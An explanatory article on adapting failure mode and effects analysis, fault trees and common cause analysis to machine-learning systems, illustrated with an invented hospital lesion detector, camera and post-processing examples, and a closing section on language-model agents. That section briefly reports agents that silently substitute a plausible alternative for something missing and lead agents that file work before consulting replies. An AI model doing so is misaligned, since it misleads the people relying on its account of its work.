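# Failure mode and common cause analysis for machine-learning systems

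## The methods, their terms and an example system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and common cause analysis are methods for working out how a system can fail, ideally before it does. In an FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the consequences of each failure. In a fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one accident, such as an unintended missile launch, and works back to the events that could cause it. Engineers usually protect against the failures found by these two methods by duplicating parts, but a single event, such as a fire, can destroy both the original and the spare. Analysts use common cause analysis to identify such events.

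Engineers developed all three for hardware, mainly missiles, aircraft and nuclear reactors. They now also use them on systems that contain machine-learned models, which are programs that developers fit to example data instead of writing rule by rule. These systems range from image classifiers to teams of language-model agents. Much of the procedure still applies, but the notion of a failure applies less well because a model that works properly still gets some of its inputs wrong.

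### Where the methods came from

Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates FMEA to 1949 and notes that the literature disagrees about the year and the organisation. Some authors credit the Ford Motor Company with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1993), a guide from a US defence information centre, credits NASA. By the 1990s most military and commercial analysts followed the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which adds a ranking step to FMEA. Its scope statement excludes software, so applying it to a learned model goes beyond its stated scope.

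According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing then applied it to the whole missile system. In the 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, Boeing's engineers credited a Bell report of 15 September 1962 with the idea and set out to calculate the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that three trees were enough for an overview of the missile, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. Boeing later wrote that the trees had helped its designers remove or control many hazards before any accident happened. The company had an interest in praising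 its own work, but it did go on to use the method in designing airliners.

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts early in the Apollo programme calculated the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back safely. The result was so low that it discouraged NASA from using numerical risk analysis, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

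Common cause analysis comes mostly from nuclear power. By 1971, fault tree tools from NASA and the aircraft industry were good enough to use on reactors, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used them. Critics attacked the study so fiercely that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed the study's executive summary. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes how the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 saved the work from irrelevance. The nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the accident.

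The danger of shared causes had become plain in the same year as the study. On 22 March 1975, a fire started at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in a cable room directly below the control room for two reactors. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, recounts how it damaged the power and control cables of both the safety systems and their backups. The first reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems and the second lost most of them. Detailed procedures for analysing such events followed over the next decades. *Common Cause Failures*, a reading list from the Norwegian university NTNU, includes nuclear guides from 1989, 1992 and 1998. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal Nuclear Safety, found that the term had no standard definition and meant different things to different people. An analyst therefore has to choose definitions and use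 them consistently.

### The terms

This section illustrates the definitions with an invented system that a hospital uses to find lesions, or patches of abnormal tissue, in medical scans. One scanner takes the image, which goes to two detection models, A and B, and to a physician's screen. A post-processing step merges the two models' detections, and the physician reviews the result. The event to avoid is a missed lesion.

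A failure mode is a specific way in which a stage or component fails to do what it should. For example, Model A might return no detection for a lesion that is visible in the image. The cause is whatever produced the failure mode. In a hardware example from the Reliability Analysis Center, the flaw is a cracked die inside a transistor, and the failure mode is the resulting open circuit, which is measurable from outside. With a learned model, the flaw is often in the training data and can be much harder to find than a crack.

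The effect is the consequence of the failure mode, and the Department of Defense has analysts record it at three levels. For model A's missed lesion, the local effect is an empty output from A. The effect at the next level up is a merged result that contains only what B found. If B and the physician also miss the lesion, the end effect is that the patient goes home without a diagnosis.

Whether an event counts as a cause, mode or effect depends on the analyst's point of view. Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with a fuel valve that cannot open. This is a failure mode to the engineer responsible for the valve, an effect of the actuator's failure to the designer of the actuator that drives it, and the mechanism behind a loss of flow to the designer of the fuel subsystem. Similarly, Model A's missed lesion is an effect for the team that prepared the training labels, a failure mode for the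 team that built the model, and a cause for whoever is analysing the hospital's whole system. Two teams can therefore correctly enter the same event in different columns of the worksheet.

The handbook also distinguishes faults from failures. A relay that stays open when it receives the right voltage has failed. A relay that closes at the wrong moment because an upstream part sent it a signal has worked correctly, but the circuit is in a bad state, and that state is a fault. Faults include all failures as well as cases like this one. If an image artefact (a streak or blur that the scanner produces) covers the lesion completely, model A's empty output is a fault but not a failure, since there was no visible lesion for the model to find. Software engineers often use "fault" in another sense. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on a dependability model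 in which a fault is an underlying defect that can produce an erroneous state and then a failure. Anyone reading analyses from both traditions should check which meaning the writer intended.

A hazard is a source of harm, as *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) defines it. It need not involve a broken part. For example, a results screen that leads physicians to skim the scans it marks as clear is a hazard even if every component meets its specification.

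The remaining terms concern dependent failures, whose joint probability differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Dependence arises in two main ways. In a common cause failure, two or more components fail from one shared cause. For example, if the people who labelled the training images skipped faint lesions, both models may learn to skip them. In a cascading failure, the failure of one component makes another fail. If post-processing drops a true detection, the physician may see an empty list, look less carefully and miss the lesion. A coupling factor is the property through which one cause can affect several components. The shared labels and the shared scanner are both coupling factors here. An artefact that hides a lesion from both models counts as a common cause even if neither model is faulty, because it defeats the redundancy.

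### Reasoning forward and reasoning backward

An FMEA is inductive, or bottom-up. The analyst assumes that one component has failed in a particular way and traces the effects. A fault tree is deductive, or top-down, so the analyst starts from an assumed accident and works back to how it happened. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare this to the work of Sherlock Holmes.

*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning in production, applies both to the doors of a driverless train. A camera and a vision model monitor the doorway, and a pressure sensor in the door is a second safeguard. Working forward from the vision model, the analyst finds two failure modes. The model can miss a person in the doorway, and the door may then close on them. It can also detect a person who is not there, which keeps the train from leaving and makes it late.

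Working backward, the analyst starts from the accident, a passenger trapped in the door, and asks what could cause it. Either the vision system misses the passenger and the pressure sensor also fails, or a human operator has overridden the safety systems. The vision system might miss the passenger because the model was wrong, the camera broke or the light was poor. The minimal cut sets of the fault tree are the smallest combinations of these events that are enough to cause the accident.

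The phantom passenger appears only in the forward analysis, because a fault tree about trapped passengers includes only events that contribute to a passenger being trapped. The pairing of a vision error with a sensor failure appears only in the backward analysis, because an FMEA considers each failure separately. Stamatelatos and colleagues conclude that a complete set of accident sequences generally requires both directions.

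### Two chains and the choice of scope

Both kinds of reasoning need a map of the system, and a system with a learned model in it has two.

The operating chain follows one input through the running system, from data capture through preprocessing, prediction and post-processing to an action by a person or a machine. In the hospital, it runs from the scanner to the physician's decision. Burton describes how a failure moves along this chain, starting with an insufficiency, which is a gap in what the model learned. A particular input, called the triggering condition, exposes the gap, and the model gives a wrong output. If post-processing doesn't compensate, the system takes an unsafe action. An analyst can look for a safeguard at any of these points.

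The development chain is the sequence of steps in which people request data, label it, and train, test and deploy the model. An FMEA of these steps is a process FMEA, the kind a factory runs on its production line. Its failure modes are mistakes in the work. For example, an annotator might leave out a box around an object, draw it in the wrong place or choose the wrong label. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists these errors among the reasons why learned vision systems are never perfect. Deployment has failure modes too. The same book describes medical imaging systems that developers trained on data from a university hospital and then installed somewhere with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Conditions that were rare in the training data become common, and the error rate rises even though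 the model hasn't changed.

The development chain and the operating chain join at the model. An effect at the end of the development chain, such as a detector that misses faint lesions, is a cause near the start of the operating chain. One lapse in labelling can therefore cause thousands of separate errors in use.

Few teams can analyse everything, so they choose a scope, and Rismani and colleagues warn that results can differ drastically with that choice. They studied text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts, at three points: the processing of training data, the integration of the model with other models in a product, and its use by professional artists. At each point they carried out both an FMEA and a System Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control and feedback instead of failed parts. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with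 8 people who had built, evaluated or managed such models. The lead author needed only about 10 to 12 hours to run one method on one scope, but the analyses were illustrative and a full one would take longer. The group found ethical and social failures as well as functional ones, with very little information about the inside of the model.

In the hospital, an analyst who draws the boundary around models A and B can study their misses in detail but will never find the scanner artefact. Widening the scope to the operating chain brings in the scanner and shows that the physician and both models look at the same image, but it still leaves out the labelling. If one team labelled the training images for both models, only someone who examines the development chain will notice, and that person may know nothing about how physicians treat an empty result. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend showing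 every interface at the boundary on the fault tree, along with the state the analyst assumes for it. A reviewer can challenge an entry such as "Scanner: assumed to deliver a readable image", but may not notice the assumption if it isn't written down.

### What counts as failure for a learned component

Boeing's two ground rules for the Minuteman fault trees show how far hardware thinking is from machine learning. Analysts were to assume that failures occur at random, and to start from the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated. A detection model that misses 5% of lesions can fully satisfy the second rule. It is undamaged and correctly connected, but it will keep missing lesions at about that rate as long as the patients and scans stay the same.

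Steel axles break more or less independently, so an engineer can reason about them with probabilities, but a model's errors are tied to particular inputs. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of an obstacle detector with an average accuracy of 99.99% that consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs. Most trained models are also deterministic, so the same image produces the same mistake every time. The chapter recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and expecting that any single prediction may be wrong.

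That advice suits a designer. An analyst needs something more exact, and the old hardware standard already asks for it: the Department of Defense requires a statement of what constitutes a failure, in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits, for each specified output. For a learned component the statement needs at least these entries:

- the type of error, for instance no detection where there is a lesion, kept apart from a detection where there is none;
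- the input conditions under which the model is supposed to work, such as the type of scanner, the patient group and the size of lesion;
- the tolerable rate of that error under those conditions;
- the severity, meaning the worst consequence that could follow.

Burton puts the middle two into mathematical form. Let A be the assumptions about the input, and let G be the guarantee that the output has to meet. Ideally G would hold for every input that satisfies A, but nobody can prove that for a realistic system, so the requirement becomes a probability:

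P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

The acceptance criterion (AC), which the team sets before testing, is the minimum acceptable probability of meeting the guarantee G. In testing, the team counts the inputs that satisfy A, finds the fraction λ of them for which G fails, and checks that 1 − λ is greater than AC. A detector that misses 50 of 1,000 lesions in the test set has λ = 0.05, so the same detector passes if AC is 0.94 and fails if AC is 0.96.

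A and G take work to write. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test. A usable version has to define what counts as a pedestrian, how distant and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the system is no longer required to detect them, and how many wrong classifications in a row the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

Even with a careful definition, the failure rate measured in testing can differ from the rate in use, because the test count weights every input equally while the rate in use depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Burton concedes that nobody can characterise these frequencies perfectly for a complex system. An average can also hide a high failure rate on one kind of input. Suppose that a detector misses 2% of ordinary lesions and 32% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of all cases. Its overall miss rate is 5%, which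 is of little use to a patient with the unusual kind. Learned models tend to do worse on rare cases because training for a low overall error rate favours common ones, as the National Academies explain. It is therefore sensible to set limits for particular groups of inputs as well as for the whole.

Once a tolerable miss rate is set, "failure" can mean either a single missed lesion or a miss rate above the limit. The probability of a single miss goes into the fault tree. A miss rate above the limit is a breach of the specification, which testing or monitoring may reveal and which calls for diagnosis and repair. A worksheet that lists both as "model fails" will confuse the causes of one with the remedies for the other. Neither is yet a failure of the whole system, because model B or the physician may still catch a missed lesion.

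### The example in numbers

The hospital's probabilities are as invented as the hospital. Each applies to a case in which the patient does have a lesion.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An image artefact hides the lesion | 0.002 |
| Model A misses the lesion | 0.05 |
| Model B misses the lesion | 0.05 |
| Post-processing drops a true detection | 0.001 |
| The physician fails to catch a lesion that the software missed | 0.1 |

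The top event, a missed lesion, requires the software to miss it and the physician to miss it too. The software can miss it in three ways. The artefact can hide it, both models can overlook it, or post-processing can throw away a detection that a model got right. One model's oversight is not enough, because the merged result keeps what the other one found. If all the events are independent, the chance that both models overlook the lesion is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the estimate for the whole system is

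(0.002 + 0.0025 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 0.00055,

or 55 missed lesions in every 100,000 cases with a lesion. Adding the three probabilities slightly overstates the total, since two of the events could happen in the same case. The exact figure is 54.9, and for probabilities this small analysts normally just add.

Of the 55 missed lesions, the artefact accounts for 20, the two models for 25 and post-processing for 10. With model A alone, the sum would be (0.002 + 0.05 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 0.0053, or 530 missed lesions in 100,000, so by this estimate the second model prevents 475 of them. That benefit comes from multiplying 0.05 by 0.05, which is correct only if the lesions that model A misses are no harder than average for model B. The factor of 0.1 for the physician rests on a similar assumption. The physician sees the same scanner's image, including the artefact, but the calculation still uses a 90%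 chance of spotting the lesion underneath.

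## Listing the failure modes from data capture to post-processing

The hospital's estimate contains five events, but in practice an analyst has to identify such events before assigning numbers to them. People who list failures from memory mostly list ones they have already seen. In an FMEA, the analyst instead goes through the system one stage at a time and asks the same questions about each.

### The procedure

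The analyst starts by writing down each stage's function in enough detail to identify how the stage could fail. For the scanner, "deliver a complete, readable image of the right patient within two minutes" is better than "take an image" because it makes clear that an image can be incomplete, unreadable, of the wrong patient or late.

The analyst then applies guide words to the function. These are short prompts such as "missing", "incorrect", "too little" and "too late". For each one, the analyst writes down any failure mode it brings to mind, along with a possible cause. Guide words come from the chemical industry's hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), in which a team works along a plant's pipes and asks what would happen with no flow, more flow or less flow.

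The last entry is the output that the next stage receives, which shows whether any later stage could detect the problem. For example, when a badly trained model outputs an empty list, post-processing receives only that list, which looks exactly like the list for a healthy patient.

Part of the hospital's worksheet might look like this:

| Stage | Guide word | Failure mode | Possible cause | What the next stage receives |
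|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Missing | Part of the scan is lost | Dropped data packets | A scan with a gap |
| Capture | Incorrect | An artefact covers the lesion | Dirty or misaligned detector | A complete image with no visible lesion |
| Capture | Too late | The scan arrives after the reading begins | Slow network | Nothing, or the patient's previous scan |
| Preprocessing | Incorrect | Brightness scaling differs from training | Scanner software update | An image much darker than the training images |
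| Preprocessing | Too little | Resizing removes fine detail | Settings chosen for large lesions | An image in which small lesions are blurred |
| Prediction | Missing | Model A returns no detection for a visible lesion | Few faint lesions in the training labels | An empty list from A |
| Prediction | Incorrect | The box is in the wrong place | Imprecise boxes in the training labels | A detection that points to healthy tissue |
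| Prediction | More | The model marks healthy tissue | Unusual but harmless anatomy | An extra detection |
| Post-processing | Missing | A true detection disappears | Threshold or merging rule | A list that is too short |
| Post-processing | Too late | The merged result is delayed | Overloaded server | No result when the physician reads the scan |

The "more" row uses one of the eleven original HAZOP words. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) checked which of them make sense for a camera that feeds a learned model. They kept nine and gave them new meanings. "Reverse", for example, now covers a pedestrian who seems to be walking towards the car but is walking away. They dropped "before" and "after" because the order in which a system notices objects doesn't affect its final picture of the scene. They added "intermittent" for an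 object that appears in some images but not others.

Molloy and McDermid concede that several of their guide words overlap and might reduce to "false positive" and "false negative". They also warn that the number of combinations can grow very large. To manage this, they recommend choosing a sensible level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result. A small set of words is enough for most stages, provided the analyst tries them all.

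### Capture

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) gives the most thorough list for this stage. It applies FMEA to an ordinary colour camera mounted on a vehicle, dividing the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. It lists 26 kinds of failure, from condensation and ice to dead pixels and a failed colour filter. Each results in either no image or an altered image at the camera's output.

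A missing image is easier to handle than an altered one. If the image processor stops responding, the rest of the system can probably detect the failure, although nobody can recover the image. The system passes an altered image to the model as it would a normal one.

Different causes can also produce the same output. A broken vibration-reduction unit gives the same blur as an out-of-focus lens, and dust on the sensor looks like dirt on the lens. Ceccarelli and Secci therefore treated each pair as one effect when they tested detection models. An analyst still needs separate rows for the causes, because the repairs differ. Anyone can wipe the outside of a lens, but removing dirt from inside it may require a specialist. Some causes lie outside the camera. For example, the laser in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, can permanently damage a camera's image sensor.

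Ceccarelli and Secci did not assign risk scores to the failures they listed, because they had no reference data to make the scores credible. Instead, they wrote software that adds the resulting damage to clean street images, produced 130 variations and ran six object detectors on them. Some failures were dangerous and others almost negligible. A hospital could do the same by adding streaks and blur to old scans, to learn which artefacts deserve attention.

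Timing needs separate analysis because a piece of data can be correct even when its timestamp is wrong. If a car travels at 30 metres per second and its camera and radar are 50 milliseconds out of step, the positions they give for a parked lorry will differ by 1.5 metres. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) lists timing errors among the faults that spoil training data, along with dropped messages, badly calibrated sensors and firmware updates that change the data format. All of these can also happen in the running system. The paper suggests comparing a sensor's current readings with a stored baseline to detect dirt, and checking one sensor against another to detect misalignment.

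A wrong protocol is harder to catch. If a technician scans a patient with the settings for a different examination, the scanner works correctly and the file passes every format check, but the image may have too little contrast to show a lesion. Only checking the settings against the physician's order would reveal the mistake.

### Preprocessing

Preprocessing should put the captured data into the form used in training, so its main failure mode is producing data in a different form.

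Suppose the hospital's scanner records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the preprocessing program divides by 4,095 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A software update then makes the scanner export values from 0 to 255. The program still divides by 4,095, so the brightest point in the image becomes 255 / 4,095, or about 0.06, and the model receives a nearly black image. No part has broken, and since 0.06 is a permissible value, no program has reported an error.

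A similar mismatch arises when one team writes the preprocessing code for training and another rewrites it for the live system. Two methods of shrinking an image can give slightly different pixel values, and a person may not see the difference. The simplest test is to run the same scan through both programs and compare the pixel values.

Repairing missing values can hide the failure that caused them. If the scanner loses a slice of the scan, the program might fill the gap by blending the slices on either side. The result looks like a complete scan. If a small lesion lay in the lost slice, the model's input will show smooth, healthy tissue there. It's safer to pass on a flag with the repaired image, so that post-processing or the physician can allow for the part that is a guess.

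Physically impossible values are easy for the analyst to identify and worth listing, even if they seem obvious. In their analysis of a radar-based cruise control, Molloy and McDermid applied "reverse" to the distance to the car ahead and got a negative distance, which the system should detect and reject. They also recall a medical device that killed two people at least partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

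### Prediction

The hospital's numbers include only misses, but a detector can fail in several other ways. Molloy and McDermid collected real examples. A system for guiding aircraft along taxiways detected the joins in the concrete as well as the painted lines. One Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, and another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. The cloud error was probably harmless, since the truck would disappear from the display as the car drove on. The moon error could have caused a rear-end collision if the car had slowed for a light that no other driver could see.

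The list also separates an object that a system never detects from one that it detects, fails to classify and then discards. Both failures produce an empty output, so a simpler list would record both as misses, but they need different remedies. More training examples may help a model that fails to detect an object, while a system that discards unfamiliar objects needs a rule for keeping them as "unknown".

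Someone has to choose how far off a position can be before it counts as a failure. In the standard evaluation for KITTI, the collection of street images that Ceccarelli and Secci used, a car counts as detected only if the detector's box and the true box overlap by at least 70%. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a 10-by-10 box sits 3 units to one side of the true one, the two share 70 units of area and cover 130, so the overlap is 54% and the detection fails. A physician who only needs to know where to look might still find a box with that overlap useful.

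A model can also assign the wrong confidence to a correct detection. By the usual standard, which Burton gives, about 80% of the objects that a model detects with a confidence of 0.8 should be real. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident. This failure mode deserves its own row because later stages act on the confidence. Molloy and McDermid note that models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training, where a warning would be most useful.

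Inputs outside the training range cause many of these failures. If the developers trained model A on adults and a technician sends it a child's scan, the model will still return a normal-looking list of detections. A sensible worksheet entry is "returns an ordinary-looking result for an unsuitable scan". The control has to be a separate check, for instance of the patient's age, because the result doesn't show that the scan was unsuitable.

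### Post-processing

Post-processing is usually ordinary code with a few adjustable numbers, and it can undo a correct prediction. In the simplest case, a threshold of 0.5 discards a faint lesion that the model detected with a confidence of 0.45. The threshold may have been sensible when the team chose it, but a retrained model can give lower scores to the same lesions. The team then has to choose the threshold again, and the code gives no warning if they forget.

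Merging can also drop a lesion from the list. When models A and B both mark one lesion, their boxes rarely match exactly, so the program needs a rule for recognising duplicates. Suppose it treats any two boxes that overlap by more than 50% as one lesion and keeps the box with the higher score. If two real lesions lie close together and their boxes overlap by 54%, the program will keep only one of them. The physician's list will then be missing a lesion even though both models were right. This is one way the hospital's event "post-processing drops a true detection" can happen.

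Burton lists plausibility checks among the common ways to catch a model's errors in post-processing. These checks need their own rows in the analysis because any filter that removes false detections can also remove true ones. For example, a check that rejects any lesion larger than those in the training set would delete some of the most advanced cases.

Systems that follow objects over time have a further step, tracking, which joins detections from successive images into a path. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Molloy and McDermid use the accident to illustrate two of their guide words. The detection was late, because the car identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, and intermittent, because the software kept changing its classification of her.

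Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement. At one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes, although she was crossing the road. An analyst who recorded only "wrong class" would send the problem to the people who trained the model. But it was the tracking code that discarded her path, and a programmer could have changed that without retraining anything.

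### The development chain

The ML FMEA, by Schmitt and colleagues, is a ready-made process FMEA for model development. It divides development into eleven steps and gives possible failures and good practices for each. The table takes one failure from each step and adds its possible effect at the hospital.

| Step | Possible failure | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Incomplete request | Nobody asks for scans with faint lesions |
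| 2. Collect data | Data that do not match the request | Clinics send scans from another examination |
| 3. Ingest data | Incomplete import | One clinic's scans never reach the training set |
| 4. Validate data | Undetected anomalies | Duplicate scans remain |
| 5. Preprocess data | Incorrect scaling | Two scanners' images have different brightness scales |
| 6. Train model | Overfitting, or learning quirks of the training examples | The model relies on a text label that one clinic prints on its scans |
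| 7. Tune model | Lack of proper evaluation | The team chooses the settings that do best on the training scans |
| 8. Analyse model | Reliance on a single measure | A 5% average hides a 32% miss rate on unusual lesions |
| 9. Deploy model | No way to return to the previous version | A faulty update stays in use during repairs |
| 10. Validate model | A test set that depends on the training set | The same patients appear in both |
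| 11. Analyse model feedback | No feedback | The team never hears of lesions that other doctors find later |

Lateness is also a failure mode in the development chain. Schmitt and colleagues point out that a slow data request can leave a model with outdated training data, for instance from the wrong season. They also advise against letting a deployed model keep learning from live data, because it could change after the team has tested it.

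Their template puts all this into a worksheet. For the preprocessing step, they print three rows:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Current practice or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias | Standardise data cleaning procedures |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect normalisation or scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
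| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering, which can lead to poor performance | Document transformations |

Feature engineering means turning raw data into the quantities a model uses. The template also has columns for the effect on the larger system, the recommended action, its owner, and the severity, occurrence and detection scores. Each team fills these in for its own project.

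The rows are a useful start but not very good. All three give the failure mode as "insufficient" preprocessing, which doesn't describe scaling by the wrong number. The causes include effects, so the reader can't tell whether to prevent bias or trace it further. Some controls barely address the causes they are listed beside. For example, documenting a transformation helps someone find a mistake later but doesn't improve poor features.

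A hospital could rewrite the second row so that the failure mode is "training images from scanner 2 are too dark". The cause would be "the program assumes that both scanners use the same brightness range", and the control would be "compare the average brightness of each batch with a reference and stop if it differs". An engineer can test that control by feeding in a deliberately wrong batch.

Going step by step makes vague remedies more specific. At *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, held in 2025 by the self-driving vehicle company Torc, the safety engineer Krzysztof Pennar described analyses in which the recommended fix is to improve the training data. He said the images may be fine and the real problem may be systematic annotation errors. Adding more images with the same errors would not help.

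The eleven steps include no separate step for annotation, and label cleaning appears only as an example under preprocessing. This is a serious gap for the hospital, because the labellers' habit of skipping faint lesions could affect both models. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since added a step for constructing the ground truth, the answers that a model learns from. It also adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system.

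The template is detailed, but there is limited evidence that the method works. The 2025 paper left demonstrating its benefits to future work. At the event that year, the method's developers said that Torc had been trying it on a model for several months. They also said that it doesn't replace a hazard analysis and won't find every unknown problem. The 2026 paper describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and calls the method proven, but it has the same lead author as the original and so comes from people with a stake in the method. A stronger test would be to give two teams the same pipeline, but only one team the template, and compare the defects they find.

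### Which errors are dangerous

A finished list may contain hundreds of failure modes without showing which ones can hurt people. Analysts score them later, but two methods designed for learned components include the consequences earlier.

Salay, Angus and Czarnecki (2019) developed Classification FMEA for models that sort things into classes. In *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving*, they use it to trace a wrong classification to what the car does as a result. They tried it on a model that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify a perception model's failure modes and their levels of risk.

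A model that sorts scans into "healthy", "benign" and "malignant" can make six different mistakes, since each of the three true classes can receive either of two wrong answers. A plain list puts all six in one row, "wrong class", which hides their different consequences. Calling a malignant lesion healthy sends a patient home with cancer, while calling a benign lesion malignant leads to an unnecessary biopsy. A model that makes ten mistakes in 1,000 scans is 99% accurate whichever kind it makes. The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes give 90, so an analyst will usually have to group those that lead to the same action.

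Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, go further and question whether there has to be a mistake at all. Their modes describe how a learned component's output, which may be accurate, can contribute to a hazardous state.

Suppose a model measures the diameter of lesions, and a hospital treats any lesion of 10 millimetres or more. The developers call a measurement accurate if it is within 1 millimetre, and the specification allows an error of up to 3 millimetres. If the model measures a 10.4-millimetre lesion as 9.8, the measurement counts as accurate, but the patient goes untreated. If the model measures a 20-millimetre lesion as 15, the error violates the specification, but the patient still gets treated. An FMEA that starts from violations of the specification would find the second error but overlook the first, although only the first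 is harmful.

Smith and colleagues also ask whether the output is the kind of performance that the developers expected from their testing. This gives four modes, which they illustrate with vehicles:

| | Accurate and hazardous | In error and hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car measures its distance correctly, but from a lane marking that is no longer valid | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is |
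| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, which is often a good move, but the rules require both aircraft to bank right | A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The "accurate" column is the main addition to an ordinary FMEA. It also lets the table cover the hospital's image artefact, because an empty list is accurate but hazardous when a streak hides a patient's lesion. Retraining the models to be more accurate on readable images would not help that patient.

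The division between expected and unexpected is less sharp, because it depends on what the developers had in mind. Smith and colleagues admit that the causes overlap and the effects on safety are much the same, but they keep the division because the remedies differ. A team can try to prevent expected problems with better data and training objectives, but for unexpected ones it has to rely more on monitoring and safeguards elsewhere in the system. Smith and colleagues present the failure modes as a guide to thinking, for use alongside an FMEA.

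### Where real systems have broken

Analysts of machine learning may focus too much on the model. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed more than a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Of 96 outages, 60 had causes that were not specific to machine learning. Many of these came from running a large job across many computers, where a scheduler might start work in the wrong order or a program might join data from different sources incorrectly.

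The study covers one pipeline at one company, from before the spread of large language models. It also counts only outages, which people notice, so it can't show how common unnoticed errors are, such as a model missing one kind of lesion. It is still a good reason to include schedulers, storage and data joins in the worksheet.

More recently, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers during August and early September 2025 without stopping the service. Anthropic explained them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The models had not changed, and all three faults were in the systems that run them.

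In one, a router sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. The error began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault was a configuration error that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (pieces of text) that should rarely appear, so some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. The last was a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. New code for choosing the next token exposed the bug, which could make the system drop the most probable token.

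In the operating chain, the router sent a correct request to the wrong place, and the other two faults corrupted the step between the model's calculations and its choice of words. Each fault would need its own row and control. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to any one cause.

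## Listing the failure modes of language models and agents

A scan passes through the hospital's system once, in a fixed series of stages. An agent is a language model that chooses its own actions and carries them out with software tools, so it may repeat the same stages dozens of times in no preset order.

Suppose the hospital also has an agent that helps technicians maintain its scanners. When a technician asks a question, the agent searches a collection of manuals, reads notes it saved in earlier sessions and may query a scanner's error log. Each result goes into the model's context, the text the model works from, and influences the agent's next step, which may be to answer, search again or send a command to a scanner.

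### What the loop changes

Small error rates matter more in tasks with many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Agents correct many of their own mistakes, so fewer than 39% of such tasks will fail. But an uncorrected mistake stays in the context, and the agent may treat it as a fact in later steps.

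An analyst can't write a separate row for each of 50 steps that the agent hasn't chosen yet, so it's more practical to analyse one pass through the loop and then apply guide words such as "repeats", "never stops" and "stops too early" to the loop as a whole. "Before" and "after", which Molloy and McDermid dropped for cameras, are useful again for agents. For example, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found that lead agents routinely filed their final document before getting replies from the agents they had consulted.

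Failures are also harder to recognise, because a language model's wrong answer usually reads as well as a right one. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of agents working with files and databases. The agents repeatedly replaced something missing with a plausible alternative. An agent asked about a scanner that the hospital doesn't own, for example, might describe a similar one without mentioning the switch. This pattern is worth a row in the worksheet, but the three models Roig studied are now old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models do this.

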